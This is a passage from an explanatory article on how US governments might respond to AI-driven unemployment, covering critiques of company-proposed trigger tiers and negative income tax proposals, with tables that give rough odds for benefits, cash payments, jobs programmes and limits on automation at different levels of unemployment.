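The trigger is the plan's weakest part. Windfall Trust points out that unemployment rises late, because firms stop hiring first, and that some of the people affected leave the labour force or never enter it. If 10% of today's American labour force were out of work, about 55.6% of adults would have a job. If participation also fell from 61.8% to 59%, the same number of jobs would mean an unemployment rate of only 5.7%, and the country would still appear to be near the first tier. Anthropic also tells governments to watch participation, wages and the labour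 share, but it ties the tiers to unemployment.

The framework also does not define "historical peaks" numerically. American unemployment reached 14.8% in 2020 and about 25% in 1933, so the highest tier would take effect at very different times depending on which peak is used.

### DeepMind's comparison, and who is writing these plans

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched an institute in September 2026 to debate what should follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its subjects include giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), written for the institute, compares eleven policies on four criteria: people's welfare and resilience, their agency and democratic power, durability across different scenarios,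 and feasibility.

A companion paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, backed by targeted industrial policy and introduced in phases. A negative income tax pays people with low earnings and withdraws the money gradually as they earn more. With a $12,000 guarantee and a 50% withdrawal rate, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. It would therefore support both the jobless and people whom AI pushes into badly paid work, and would cost far less up front than a UBI of the same size.

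The United States came close to adopting one in 1970, when the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's guaranteed income for poor families. The plan, which worked in a similar way, died in the Senate. The companion paper rated its options with an automated, multi-agent method, which organises judgements but gives little evidence of what a legislature would pass.

Both companies sell the technology that may displace the workers, and both would gain if the public accepted it. Windfall Trust observes that under Anthropic's plan the government pays for the damage, although the company says it will pay its fair share and is open to a later tax on AI use. Windfall would find the offer more convincing if Anthropic gave the public shares when it listed on the stock market, which it had not promised to do. The proposals could still be good, but the companies have a reason to prefer paying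 people afterwards to restricting AI beforehand, so Anthropic's support for limits at 10% unemployment is more surprising than its support for benefits.

Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the AI companies' plans cannot work, because the people affected by a change usually have to force the powerful to accept a social contract. Roosevelt's and Sweden's reforms in the 1930s support this, since both followed election victories, but Congress passed the pandemic payments before the unemployed had organised. Crises can produce generous support quickly, though it may not last without an organised group to defend it.

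The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects to ambitious plans because every American state already has unemployment insurance, while a UBI would need large new systems and decisions about eligibility and oversight. Dynan and colleagues similarly prefer policies that a government could start small and expand, including a modernised version of the aid for workers displaced by imports.

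### Which responses are most likely

The rankings below are judgements based on precedent, cost, speed and party support. They are for the United States, and they assume that AI causes the joblessness and that output keeps growing. Each percentage is a rough guess at the chance that the federal government, or many states, will adopt a new or much larger measure of that kind within two years of joblessness reaching that level. The percentages do not estimate how well the measures would work.

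Even an unemployment rate of 6% would be a sharp break with the recent trend. Windfall Trust reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will temporarily displace just over 9% of American workers over ten years. If they were unemployed for a year on average, that would add about one percentage point to today's 4% rate.

**About 6% unemployment (10 million people)**

| Rank, response and chance | Precedent | Cost | Speed | Party support |
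|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More money for training (85%) | Federal programmes since the 1960s | Low; job-training vouchers now cost $500 million a year | Months | Nearly all parties |
| 2. State limits on AI in particular occupations (75%) | Illinois, California | Almost none to the state | One legislative session | Both parties in the states |
| 3. Longer unemployment benefits (45%) | 2002 and 2008, at under 6% | About $5,200 a person for 13 weeks at $400 | Weeks | Democrats; Republicans in recessions |
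| 4. Wage insurance or credits for keeping staff (20%) | A small scheme for workers hit by imports | Billions | A year or more | Some in both parties |
| 5. A national tax on replacing workers (5%) | None | Raises money | Years | Mostly the left |
| 6. Guaranteed jobs, a shorter week or a UBI (2%) | None at this level | Up to $3.2 trillion for a UBI | Years | The left of the Democratic Party |

**About 10% unemployment (17 million people)**

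| Rank, response and chance | Precedent | Cost | Speed | Party support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Longer unemployment benefits (95%) | 1982, 2009, 2020 | About $160 billion for all benefits in 2010 | Weeks | Both parties, at least at first |
| 2. More money for training (85%) | 2009 | Billions | Months | Nearly all parties |
| 3. Cheques or tax cuts for most households (70%) | 2009, 2020, 2021 | About $320 billion for $1,200 per adult | Weeks | Both, less so in opposition |
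| 4. Hiring credits or lower payroll taxes (60%) | 2010 and 2011 | About $110 billion a year for the 2011 cut | Months | Both parties |
| 5. National limits or taxes on replacing workers (25%) | Few | Little, or raises money | A year or more | The left; some populist Republicans |
| 6. A large public jobs programme (15%) | About 750,000 jobs in 1978 | $52 billion for a million jobs at $25 an hour | A year | Democrats |
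| 7. A permanent UBI or negative income tax (3%) | The House vote in 1970 | $0.7 trillion or more for a UBI | Years | Few in either party |

**About 20% unemployment (34 million people)**

| Rank, response and chance | Precedent | Cost | Speed | Party support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benefits for nearly all jobless people, renewed repeatedly (95%) | 2020–21 | Up to $830 billion a year | Weeks or months | Both parties |
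| 2. Repeated cash payments to most households (85%) | Three rounds in 2020–21 | About $320 billion a round | Weeks | Both at first |
| 3. Higher taxes on top incomes, capital or AI (65%) | 1932, when the top rate rose from 25% to 63% | Raises money | One to two years | Democrats; Republicans split |
| 4. A large public jobs programme (50%) | Four million people hired in the winter of 1933–34 | About $210 billion for four million jobs | Months | Democrats; some Republicans |
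| 5. National limits on replacing workers (45%) | Italy banned most economic dismissals in 2020–21 | Little public money | Weeks by emergency law | The left and populists |
| 6. A shorter standard week (25%) | 1933 | Falls mainly on employers | Months | Democrats |
| 7. A permanent UBI or negative income tax (20%) | The House vote in 1970 | $0.7 trillion or more for a UBI | Years | Democrats divided, most Republicans opposed |

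Unemployment benefits rise to first place at 10% unemployment because Congress has extended them in every deep recession and the states can pay them through existing systems. Training is left out of the last table because at 20% it would accompany almost every other policy and resolve nothing. Limits on replacing workers become much more likely as unemployment rises, because they cost the government little and voters can easily see whom they help. They are the hardest to rank because no rich democracy has tried a general limit on automation in modern times.

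The low estimate of a UBI's chances would be wrong if governments kept renewing cash payments. A government that had sent everyone a cheque every few months for three years would have something close to a basic income, and might find the payments too popular to stop. But Congress let the pandemic payments end when jobs were coming back.

European governments would probably start with short-time work and early retirement, which they have used before and which both employers and unions like. They would need fewer new laws to support people whose benefits run out, because most already have some minimum income scheme. Their budgets would limit them more, particularly in countries that buy their AI from abroad.

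The most likely measures in all three tables are temporary, so if high unemployment lasted, they would continue only if legislators kept renewing them. After the financial crisis, Congress repeatedly extended unemployment benefits, then let the extensions lapse in December 2013, when unemployment was still 6.7%. About 1.3 million people lost their payments at once.
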